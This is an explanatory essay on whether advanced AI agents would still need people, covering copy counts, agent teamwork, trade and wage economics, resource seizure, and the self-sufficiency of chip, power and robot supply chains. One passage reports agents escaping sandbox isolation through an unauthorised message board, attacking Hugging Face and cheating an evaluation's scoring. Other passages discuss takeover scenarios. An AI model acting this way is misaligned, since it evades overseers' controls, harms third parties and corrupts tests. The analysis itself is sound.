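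According to *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copying is so fast that once AI systems were capable enough for a million copies to take over the world, a million copies would soon exist. The page guesses that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, though it puts little weight on comparing instances with people.

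If the Manhattan Project's 100,000 people each worked 2,000 hours a year for three years, they worked 600 million hours. Running day and night, 200,000 instances would work as many hours in about four months. This comparison assumes that an instance gets as much done in an hour as a person does, and that the work can be divided freely. If 5 per cent of a job has to be done in sequence, even a million copies can finish it at most 20 times faster than one.

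More importantly, most of the project's workers were not doing research. At its peak in June 1944 it employed about 129,000 people, including roughly 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators. Copies of a language model could have taken over much of the physicists' work, but they could not have done the construction. Grace's figure is therefore a poor measure of how many minds it takes to design a bomb, though it is a fair reminder that building one takes a lot of other work.

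Holden Karnofsky gives a much larger estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Cold Takes. He argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Using Cotra's earlier estimates of computing costs, he calculates that the computation needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

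The number is so large because training takes far more computation than running one copy. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and a copy performs 10^14 operations per second. Each copy performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the training computation would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. But at the 1 kilowatt per agent used earlier, those copies would need 300 gigawatts, more than five times what all the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. An agent can multiply its workforce almost instantly only up to the number of copies that existing chips and power stations can support.

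That number could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends in hardware, investment and algorithms lasted another decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, enough to run more AI instances than there are people for every instance that can run today. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and list collectives of many agents as one of four ways it might arise. On this definition, a single superintelligent system could be a society of agents.

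### How well groups of agents work together

Many copies of an agent are only useful together if they can coordinate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and a final step combines their answers. Centralised teams have a coordinator, decentralised teams have members who talk to one another directly, and hybrid teams have both. The study covers 260 configurations, with six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the designs had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so that differences in results would come from how the agents were organised.

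More capable models did better on average under every design, but the value of teamwork depended heavily on the task. The first version of the study, which covered 180 configurations and four sets of tasks, reported that centralised teams scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts of a question. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Teamwork also brought little or no benefit once a single agent could score above about 45 per cent.

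The last result applies only to tasks small enough for one agent to attempt. A stronger agent may take on larger tasks, and so may still need other agents. The computing budget was also fixed, so messages between agents used computation that a single agent could have spent on the task. An agent that copies itself onto idle machines gains computation, so it does not face this trade-off.

Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) argues that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because they have to communicate with everyone already there. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect in teams of agents that build web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the agents' effort.

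A simple formula produces the same pattern. Suppose a job takes W tokens of work, which n agents divide equally, and each agent spends c tokens on communicating with each of the others. The number of tokens per agent is then

W/n + c(n − 1)

The number of tokens used per agent is lowest when the number of agents, n, is the square root of W/c, so a minimum at eight agents implies that W is 64c. A single agent would use 64c tokens for the whole job. Eight agents would together use 120c, nearly twice as many, and 32 agents would use 1,056c. A team of eight is worthwhile only if finishing sooner or producing better work justifies the extra tokens.

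Larger groups can avoid much of this overhead if their members do not all talk to one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them. A group of about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and they then worked together for days on getting the scoring system to accept it.

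The incident shows that agents can form a large working group without people organising it. It is weaker evidence about how efficient such a group is, because nobody ran a comparison with fewer agents or with agents that could not communicate. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI to examine what happened.

### Needing other minds and needing people

An agent with a great deal to do is likely to need many minds, because each mind can attend to only so much at once and none can observe everything the others observe. Greater intelligence might let fewer minds do the same work, but it would not remove these limits. The other minds need not be human and could be copies of the agent. A million cooperating copies would be a society in Hayek's sense, with the same problem of using scattered knowledge.

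The need for independent checking is less clear-cut. AI systems trained by different companies on different data might provide it, but systems that learned from much the same text may share many errors. People would remain useful as checkers as long as their mistakes differed from those of the machines, even if they made more mistakes overall.

Agents need people, rather than more copies of themselves, when people have something the copies lack, such as unwritten skill, hands or control of a resource. Copper was scarce during the Second World War, so the Manhattan Project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make electromagnets for separating uranium. A million extra physicists might have designed magnets that needed less silver, but they would still have needed metal, and they would have had to get its holder's agreement or find a way to take it.

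A powerful agent could stop needing people for some things while still depending on them for others. It might learn a technician's skill from recordings, and robots might replace construction workers, while people continued to own the land and the mines. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need assistants. But a weaver with such a loom would still have to get wool from someone who kept sheep.

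## Whether AI agents would gain by trading with humans

Some economists expect AI systems and people to trade much as a weaver buys wool from a shepherd, which may leave both better off. Based on a result that the economist David Ricardo published in 1817, they think trade could benefit both sides even if AI became better than people at every job.

For now, the firms and people who own AI systems do the trading and keep the proceeds. An agent could trade for itself only if it could own property and enforce contracts, which would probably require legal rights it does not have. The economics is much the same whether the owner or the agent trades, as long as nobody can take what they want instead of trading for it.

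### Comparative advantage

A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other output to make it than its trading partner does. It can have this advantage even if it is worse at making everything. Yudkowsky doubts that the principle will protect people from AI, but he illustrates it in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia is faster at making both.

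| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns. Sylvania then swaps 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Each country ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trading saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

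The price in this example is two buns per hot dog, but any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns would benefit both countries. Ricardo showed that such a price exists whenever the two sides' relative costs differ, however much more productive one side is overall. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, the range would still be 1.5 to 2.25.

The same range limits what Sylvanians can earn. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour, so selling to Freedonia brings in at most 2.25 buns an hour, however rich Freedonia becomes. If a Sylvanian needs three buns an hour to survive, trade helps but does not prevent starvation.

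Ricardo's result also assumes that both countries survive and keep their property, that neither can force the other to trade, and that trading costs little. The lower limit of 1.5 buns depends on these assumptions, because Sylvanians can refuse a worse price only while they still have the means to bake for themselves.

### Why scarce computation might leave work for people

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that even if AI one day does every task better than any human, computation will be limited at any given time, and people need none of it to do their work. Its owners will therefore reserve it for its most valuable uses and leave the rest of the work to people.

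In Smith's example, a certain amount of computation can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour. Using the computation for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

Readers often told Smith that he had failed to imagine how cheap computation would become. He replied that his argument holds however abundant computation is, because more AI makes people richer, richer people want more from AI, and that demand keeps computation too expensive for its least valuable uses. He thinks that if income per person reached $10 million, rich people would not hesitate to pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

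His example nevertheless depends on the price of computation. Suppose supply grows until the computation for one appointment costs $900. A patient who sees the AI doctor then gets something worth $1,000 and comes out $100 ahead. The human doctor's appointment is worth $200, so the human must charge $100 or less to compete. If the computation costs less than $800, the patient does better with the AI even if the human works for free.

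A patient who needs one good appointment cannot replace it with five worse ones. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that much work is like this. A less reliable surgeon puts the patient at greater risk, and a less reliable driver puts the van at greater risk. In such jobs, a low wage may not make up for lower quality.

In May 2026 the economics website Econlib published a defence of Smith's position based on physical limits. According to the article, the gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate would be one carbon atom wide, or 0.34 nanometres. The article concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser, which is less than the 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability.

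The calculation compares the spacing of gates with the width of one gate, and it treats a ratio of lengths as a ratio of areas. It also leaves out better software and lower margins, which the size of an atom does not limit. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the company's leading chip of 2016, so a 280-fold saving in two years must have come mostly from these two sources.

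### The wage ceiling

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work using computation that rents for $3. No employer will then pay a bookkeeper more than $3 for that hour, however rich society has become. In general,

highest hourly wage = computation needed to do an hour of the work × rental price of computation

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given job. More chips tend to lower the rental price, and more demand for AI tends to raise it. Because the computation needed does not go up, the ceiling rises only if the rental price does. The table starts with a ceiling of $3 and applies the 3.2-fold yearly fall in computation that Tadepalli reports for a graduate-level science test.

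| Yearly change in computation needed | Yearly change in rental price | Ceiling after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $3.00 |
| None | Doubles | $24.00 |
| Halves | Doubles | $3.00 |
| Falls 3.2-fold | Doubles | $0.73 |
| Falls 3.2-fold | None | $0.09 |

Smith's argument requires the rental price to rise at least as fast as the computation needed for each task falls. So far it has not. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a 13-fold yearly fall. These prices reflect both the rental price and the computation needed for each task, and they fell while demand grew enormously. At such rates, a $3 ceiling would drop to between 23 and 60 cents within a year.

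However, the ceiling applies only to work that AI can do, and answering test questions is not the same as doing a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Jobs like these have no ceiling yet, because no amount of computation can currently replace the worker.

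### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages end up if the ceiling eventually covers everything. He assumes that AI can do every type of work with some finite amount of computation, and that the world's supply of computation grows without limit. The amount of any one type of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

L is the number of hours people spend on a job, Q is the computation devoted to it, and α is the computation that replaces one hour of human work. For physical jobs, Q also includes the energy that machines use.

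Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and moving goods are likely examples. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests that it might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. Computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

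Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the world's total computation, H is the computation needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output that one unit of computation produces. Each worker earns A multiplied by the computation needed to replace that worker, which equals the wage ceiling. In supplementary work that only people do, they earn less than their ceiling, since otherwise employers would automate the work.

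AI does some of everything despite the gains from specialising that Ricardo showed, just as Freedonia went on making hot dogs after it began to trade. If Freedonia were vastly larger than Sylvania, it would make most of both foods, and competition would set the price at Freedonia's own cost of 2.25 buns per hot dog. Sylvania would then receive the whole gain from trade. Likewise, in Restrepo's formula, the owners of computers earn A × Q whether or not anyone else works, so in this limit AI gains nothing by trading with people.

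#### How far wages would fall

Labour's share of income in the simplest case is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as computing capacity grows. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a person's work at 10^15 to 10^18. With eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow 8,000-fold to 8-million-fold before its owners earned half of all income. This would take roughly 8 to 13 years at the 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, although power shortages could slow it considerably.

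Workers' share can shrink without their wages falling. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what it used to. In a competitive economy, a small group's wages equal the output that would be lost if it left. If the group could produce more than its wages in the zone, moving there would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient.

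This can be true even if wages fall to $3 an hour. In the model, goods are made only from work and computation, so lower wages make goods cheaper, and $3 buys at least as much on average as the old wage did. The proof fails if production also requires something scarce that work cannot create, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

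Individual workers can also lose even if the total rises. If computation is the main constraint on automation, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If algorithms are the constraint, a breakthrough can automate the last task a worker is paid well for, and their wage drops to the ceiling at once.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would benefit. They point out that Restrepo's proof compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today would move from partial to full automation. They also note that materials such as rare earths could limit growth, and that customers may never accept a machine in place of an athlete.

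Their main criticism is that Restrepo takes the growth of computation for granted. The price of ordinary processors, adjusted for quality, fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Slow automation would help workers for longer, as Smith hopes. But the prices of language models have recently fallen several times faster than the yearly halving considered in that study.

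### Horses and the cost of living

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles appeared, yet their number in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to under 5 million by around 1960. Smith acknowledges this problem and explains that land for city stables and the time people spent caring for horses became more valuable in other uses, although feed did not become scarce. Horses could still do useful work, but it was often worth less than the cost of keeping them.

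Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), explains how this could happen to people. He adds land to the Cobb–Douglas formula:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, including the work of AI systems, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is now the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which falls as L grows.

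In a Cobb-Douglas production function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages would fall by about 94 per cent if AI made labour a thousand times more plentiful and nothing else changed. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by only half, and technology that doubled output would restore them. Wages are therefore most at risk while AI labour is growing faster than capital such as factories and roads. Land has a small effect in this function, but it would have a much larger one if land and labour were complements with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

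Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years. It cannot do so forever, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His personal guess, which does not come from the formula, is that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

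A rough calculation shows how people and AI could come to compete for land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size could supply perhaps 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough for 10 to 20 agents at the 1 kilowatt each assumed earlier. If all other suitable land were taken, someone who lived on wages would have to outbid those agents for the land that grows their food. This competition is a long way off, because the world has plenty of desert to fill with solar panels first.

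Smith expects that governments would step in before people starved, by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of energy. Newman points out that this is a prediction about politics, and that economics alone therefore doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Smith has since moved towards this view. When he republished the essay in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy, and he called for some legal limit on data centres.

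Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, and many can vote. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. This is plausible for people who have investments. Others would depend on governments to redistribute some of the gains.

### When trade costs too much

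A capable agent might also find people too slow to be worth dealing with. At 1.5 buns per hot dog, the lowest price Sylvania would accept, Freedonia saves 12 minutes of work on each hot dog it buys. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster, it would save only 0.72 seconds, so it would be better off making its own hot dogs if ordering and checking each one took a second.

Newman expects that a lot of human work wouldn't be worth trading for, because an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. Large orders reduce this problem, since a single contract could cover a year's supply of hot dogs. Trade would be hardest to sustain in jobs that need constant instructions or inspection. Newman also thinks the work left to people might change faster than they could retrain.

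Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison of people with ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about Restrepo's paper. Ants might have something useful to offer a much more powerful species, such as perhaps cleaning the inside of a pipe, but nobody can ask them to do it. People and AI systems already share a language, so the comparison exaggerates how hard it would be for them to make a deal.

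### When taking is more profitable

Even if trade is profitable, taking the other side's property may be more so. Suppose Sylvanians make 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and trade 15 of them to Freedonia for 30 buns, while Freedonians could make 75 hot dogs in the same time. If kitchens were scarce and workers were not, Freedonia could seize Sylvania's kitchens, staff them itself and have all 75 hot dogs without giving up any buns. An AI that can copy itself is in this position whenever it has spare chips to run the copies on. As a historical example, Yudkowsky says that Europeans could have profited by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but that the land was often worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

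Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect all of the Sun's light would give up only that fraction by letting the Earth keep its share, which he compares to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man can easily afford it but has no reason to agree unless he cares about the person asking or gets something worth more in return. To get the light by trade, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light.

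Taking things by force also has risks. Fighting can destroy the property, the victims may win, and others may refuse to deal with the attacker afterwards. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an AI so powerful that these risks are negligible. A weaker agent may well do better by buying what it needs.

### How long computation stays scarce

Smith's case depends heavily on how fast the supply of computation grows. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, based on the most advanced models.

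Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours a week, or 4 to 20 per cent of the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. Even if the agents could do any job as well and as fast as a person, most work would still be left for people. But if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the agents would match the whole workforce in hours after another one to two years. Epoch AI also estimates that the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models. Physical work would take longer to automate because it also needs robots.

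If computation becomes abundant, people's living standards will depend less on what they can sell and more on what they own. Smith warns that a few owners of AI could become far richer than everyone else, and Thompson and colleagues add that such wealth could bring overwhelming political power. Smith also worries that AI systems might one day demand ownership of the machines they run on.

Trade itself would give an AI less and less reason to respect human property. An agent in the limit of Restrepo's model would lose nothing if people stopped trading with it, so threatening to stop could not deter it from taking their land. Any restraint would have to come from its own goals or from what people, governments or other AI systems could do to it in response.

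## Producing chips, power and machines without people

An AI that gains nothing by trading with people may still need them to run. Restrepo's model assumes computers can do every kind of work, including the work of making more computers. People currently do a large share of that work, and machines would have to take over all of it before AI systems could last without people.

### From quartz to a running data centre

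A chip begins as quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Miners dig it up, and smelters heat it with carbon to remove the oxygen. Chemical plants then purify the silicon until fewer than one atom in a billion is something else. Other factories melt it, pull it into a single large crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. The crucibles that hold the molten silicon are made of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, both companies that mine quartz there had to stop work.

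A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer in layers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material below and repeat the process dozens of times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print with it. Each machine produces its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and contains more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Other factories then test the chips, join them to memory and mount them in servers.

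Some of these steps need far fewer people than others. In a modern chip factory, carriers on overhead tracks move the wafers from machine to machine, and Timothy B. Lee suspects that companies have already automated most of the routine work. The remaining workers mainly install, adjust and repair the machines, often using skills that nobody has written down. TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people. A large data centre takes thousands of workers to build but perhaps only a few hundred to run. Power stations need fuel deliveries and regular inspections, and repair crews have to travel to power lines that storms bring down.

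Nobody has counted the people needed to sustain today's AI systems. In the discussion with Lee, Cotra guessed tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute it. For comparison, 1 per cent of the world's workforce is about 36 million people. Any count depends on how much of the supply chain it includes, because chip factories need solvents, solvent makers need lorries, and all of their workers need food. Cotra would like researchers to go through the whole chain, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how the number of people changes.

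### How quickly the machines would fail

AI Impacts gives graphics processors a life of about five to seven years. Suppose that chips last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, so that an old chip is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. If nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

e^(−t/6)

About 61 per cent of the chips would remain after three years and 19 per cent after ten. Keeping a million chips running would require about 167,000 new ones a year.

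Real chips may follow a different curve. If they wear out with age, more would survive the first few years and fewer would reach the tenth. Owners also retire many working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so an AI with no prospect of new chips could keep old ones running longer. It could also write more efficient software. If the computation needed for a task kept falling 3.2-fold a year, as in the estimate from science tests given earlier, then after three years the surviving 61 per cent could do about 20 times as much work as the full stock did at the start. But efficiency can't improve at that rate forever, and the chips would keep failing.

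The calculation also leaves out power, which would fail much sooner. Gas-fired power stations need a continuous supply by pipeline, and coal-fired stations usually store only several weeks' fuel. When a fault occurs, automatic switches disconnect lines and generators, and often someone has to find and repair the damage before reconnecting them. Without people, much of the grid would probably fail within days. Backup generators at data centres typically have fuel for a few days at most. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years, until too many of its pumps, fans or power converters broke.

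### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. That infrastructure must already exist when the humans die, because if people were still running the power grid, AI systems might be unable to build robots fast enough to keep it going. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that, over a longer period, the systems would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

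In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines three stages of automation by what would happen to a sector's output if people or machines stopped working in it.

Machines reach adequacy when they can produce something, however little, without people. Farming has not reached this stage yet. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but without people the machines would sit idle and output would fall by 100 per cent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines are complements.

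Parity comes when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing all the people. For example, an AI laboratory would be past parity if its progress fell by 50 per cent without its staff and by 70 per cent without its AI. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that. She still expects current agents would get stuck within weeks if they ran a laboratory alone.

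Supremacy is the stage at which removing people increases output. Chess has reached this stage, since a person who overrules a chess program makes it play worse. Cotra expects AI research to reach supremacy within a year of parity, and the production of chips, power and robots to follow once companies have built enough machines for AI to operate.

Machines that could make chips without people would still not be self-sufficient if they made too few to replace those that fail. For AI computing capacity to keep growing 2.6-fold a year while chips fail at the rate assumed above, factories must ship nearly seven times as much computing power as failures remove. Output could therefore fall by about 85 per cent from that level without reducing total capacity. But if the machines could not make an essential part, such as the mirrors in a lithography machine, chip output would eventually fall to zero.

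### Why Cotra and Lee disagree about timing

In early 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

#### Hands and skill

Cotra and Lee disagree first about whether today's robots have good enough bodies. Lee accepts that humanoid robots can walk and pick things up, but he thinks their hands are far worse than human hands, which have many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it. Clara Collier, the chair, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record the touch data robots would need to learn such skills. The usual reply is that robots can make up for a weak sense with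 a different one. Self-driving cars, for example, use radar and laser scanners because cameras can't do everything a human eye does.

Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and there is good evidence for this. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that people have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Simple hardware can evidently do a lot of skilled work under good control. But as AI Impacts notes, most people have capable hands and still find it hard to learn a manual skill, so a robot with good hands would still have to learn each trade.

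#### Durability and cost

Lee's argument about durability seems stronger. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a robot is not worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Better control software could reduce wear, but engineers would still have to find parts that last, and testing them takes time.

Lee also thinks that useful robots spread more slowly than their abilities suggest. Six years before the discussion, he wrote about the small delivery robots that Starship operated at a university. They worked well and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee doubts that they needed any major technical breakthrough to spread, and suspects that repairs, supervision and low profits held them back.

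Lee expects firms to buy a cheap specialised machine that does 95 to 99 per cent of the work in most jobs, and to pay a person to do the rest. This could make an economy extremely productive while its AI systems still depend on people. Cotra replies that AI companies have strong reasons to automate chip production in particular, because they expect to want far more chips than TSMC plans to make.

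#### Scale

Cotra asked whether an AI population with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, each wearing a camera and an earpiece and following an AI's instructions. Lee thinks it would need far more, probably tens of millions, because the jobs machines can't do are scattered across the world. If an AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the machines there can't. He thinks an AI could direct a whole society of willing people this way at least a decade before robots could replace them.

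Lee expects that going from a humanoid robot that works as well as a person to 100 million or a billion of them will take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks that if production were doubling every year, forecasters should extrapolate that trend, as they do for solar panels. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs can be extrapolated but thinks nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough. He also concedes that quality and quantity can substitute for each other. If robots were cheap and durable but clumsy, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them.

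Cotra's forecast depends on large gains in general intelligence over the next ten years, while Lee relies mostly on how slowly earlier robots spread. Those robots did not have very capable AI to control or improve them, so their history is less informative if Cotra is right about intelligence. That history is still good evidence about repair costs and how long companies take to build factories.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) concludes that full self-sufficiency could take much longer, more than a century at current levels of technology. It lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive without people, including self-repair, spare parts and a sustainable energy supply. The estimate is weak evidence, because Yamakawa asked chatbots to rate each technology's difficulty on a five-point scale, and the highest rating was defined to mean that a problem might take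 over a century to solve.

### How many robots exist and how long they last

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type were made in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
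| Drone | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière do not expect this, because the trend starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Industrial robots are much more common. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that the total number installed would pass 5 million in 2025.

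Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. The main exception is precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six, so current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more. However, reducers don't have to be made as precisely as chips, and Denain and Rivière expect suppliers, particularly Chinese ones, to expand quickly.

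A factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures assume that people run the expansion without help from superintelligent AI or the robots themselves.

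The number of robots at work depends on how many are made and how long they last. Making 10 million a year would maintain a fleet of 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, but only 10 million if each lasted one year. If each lasted a week and nobody repaired it, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. A fleet of 100 million robots, Lee's lower figure, therefore requires either robots that last about a decade or production much higher than 10 million a year.

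Manufacturers publish little about how often humanoids fail. The company Figure reported in 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours loading parts at a BMW factory, and that the forearm failed most often. A full-time employee works more hours than that in a year. *Physical AI* (2026), a long review by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, emphasizes reliability and long-term deployment. For self-sufficiency, the most useful figure would be the hours of repair a robot needs per hour of work. If robots had to spend more than an hour repairing one another for every hour they worked, they could not maintain themselves or a power station.

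### Closure and the last few per cent

Closure is the share of its parts and materials that a production system can make itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the best-known study of closure, in which a NASA-sponsored team designed a factory that could copy itself on the Moon in the summer of 1980. The factory would start from a 100-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical plants, workshops, computers and solar panels, which would build more of the same from lunar soil.

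The team divided closure into three requirements. The factory must be able to make all of its parts from the available materials (matter closure), generate enough energy to do so (energy closure), and control every process involved (information closure). It must also make enough of each part, and make it quickly enough.

Designers can find gaps by listing every part and asking which machine makes it. If no machine does, they add one, and its parts join the list. Suppose each part adds m new parts on average, each of which adds m more. If m is below 1, the list grows to 1/(1 − m) times its original length, which is 10 times at m = 0.9 and 100 times at m = 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team found no reason in principle why a factory could not achieve complete closure, but nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

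Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible for particular products. Engineers called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", because the system would need only small amounts of them but could not make them. These parts included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light enough to send from Earth.

The last few per cent are expensive partly because some elements are rare. The soil a factory must process to get enough of one element, in kilograms per kilogram of finished machinery, is

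R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and copper only 14.4 parts per million. If the machinery were half iron and 0.1 per cent copper, each kilogram of it would require about 4 kilograms of soil for the iron but 75 for the copper. With only 4 kilograms, the factory would have about 99.8 per cent of the combined mass it needed from these two elements, but almost no copper for wire.

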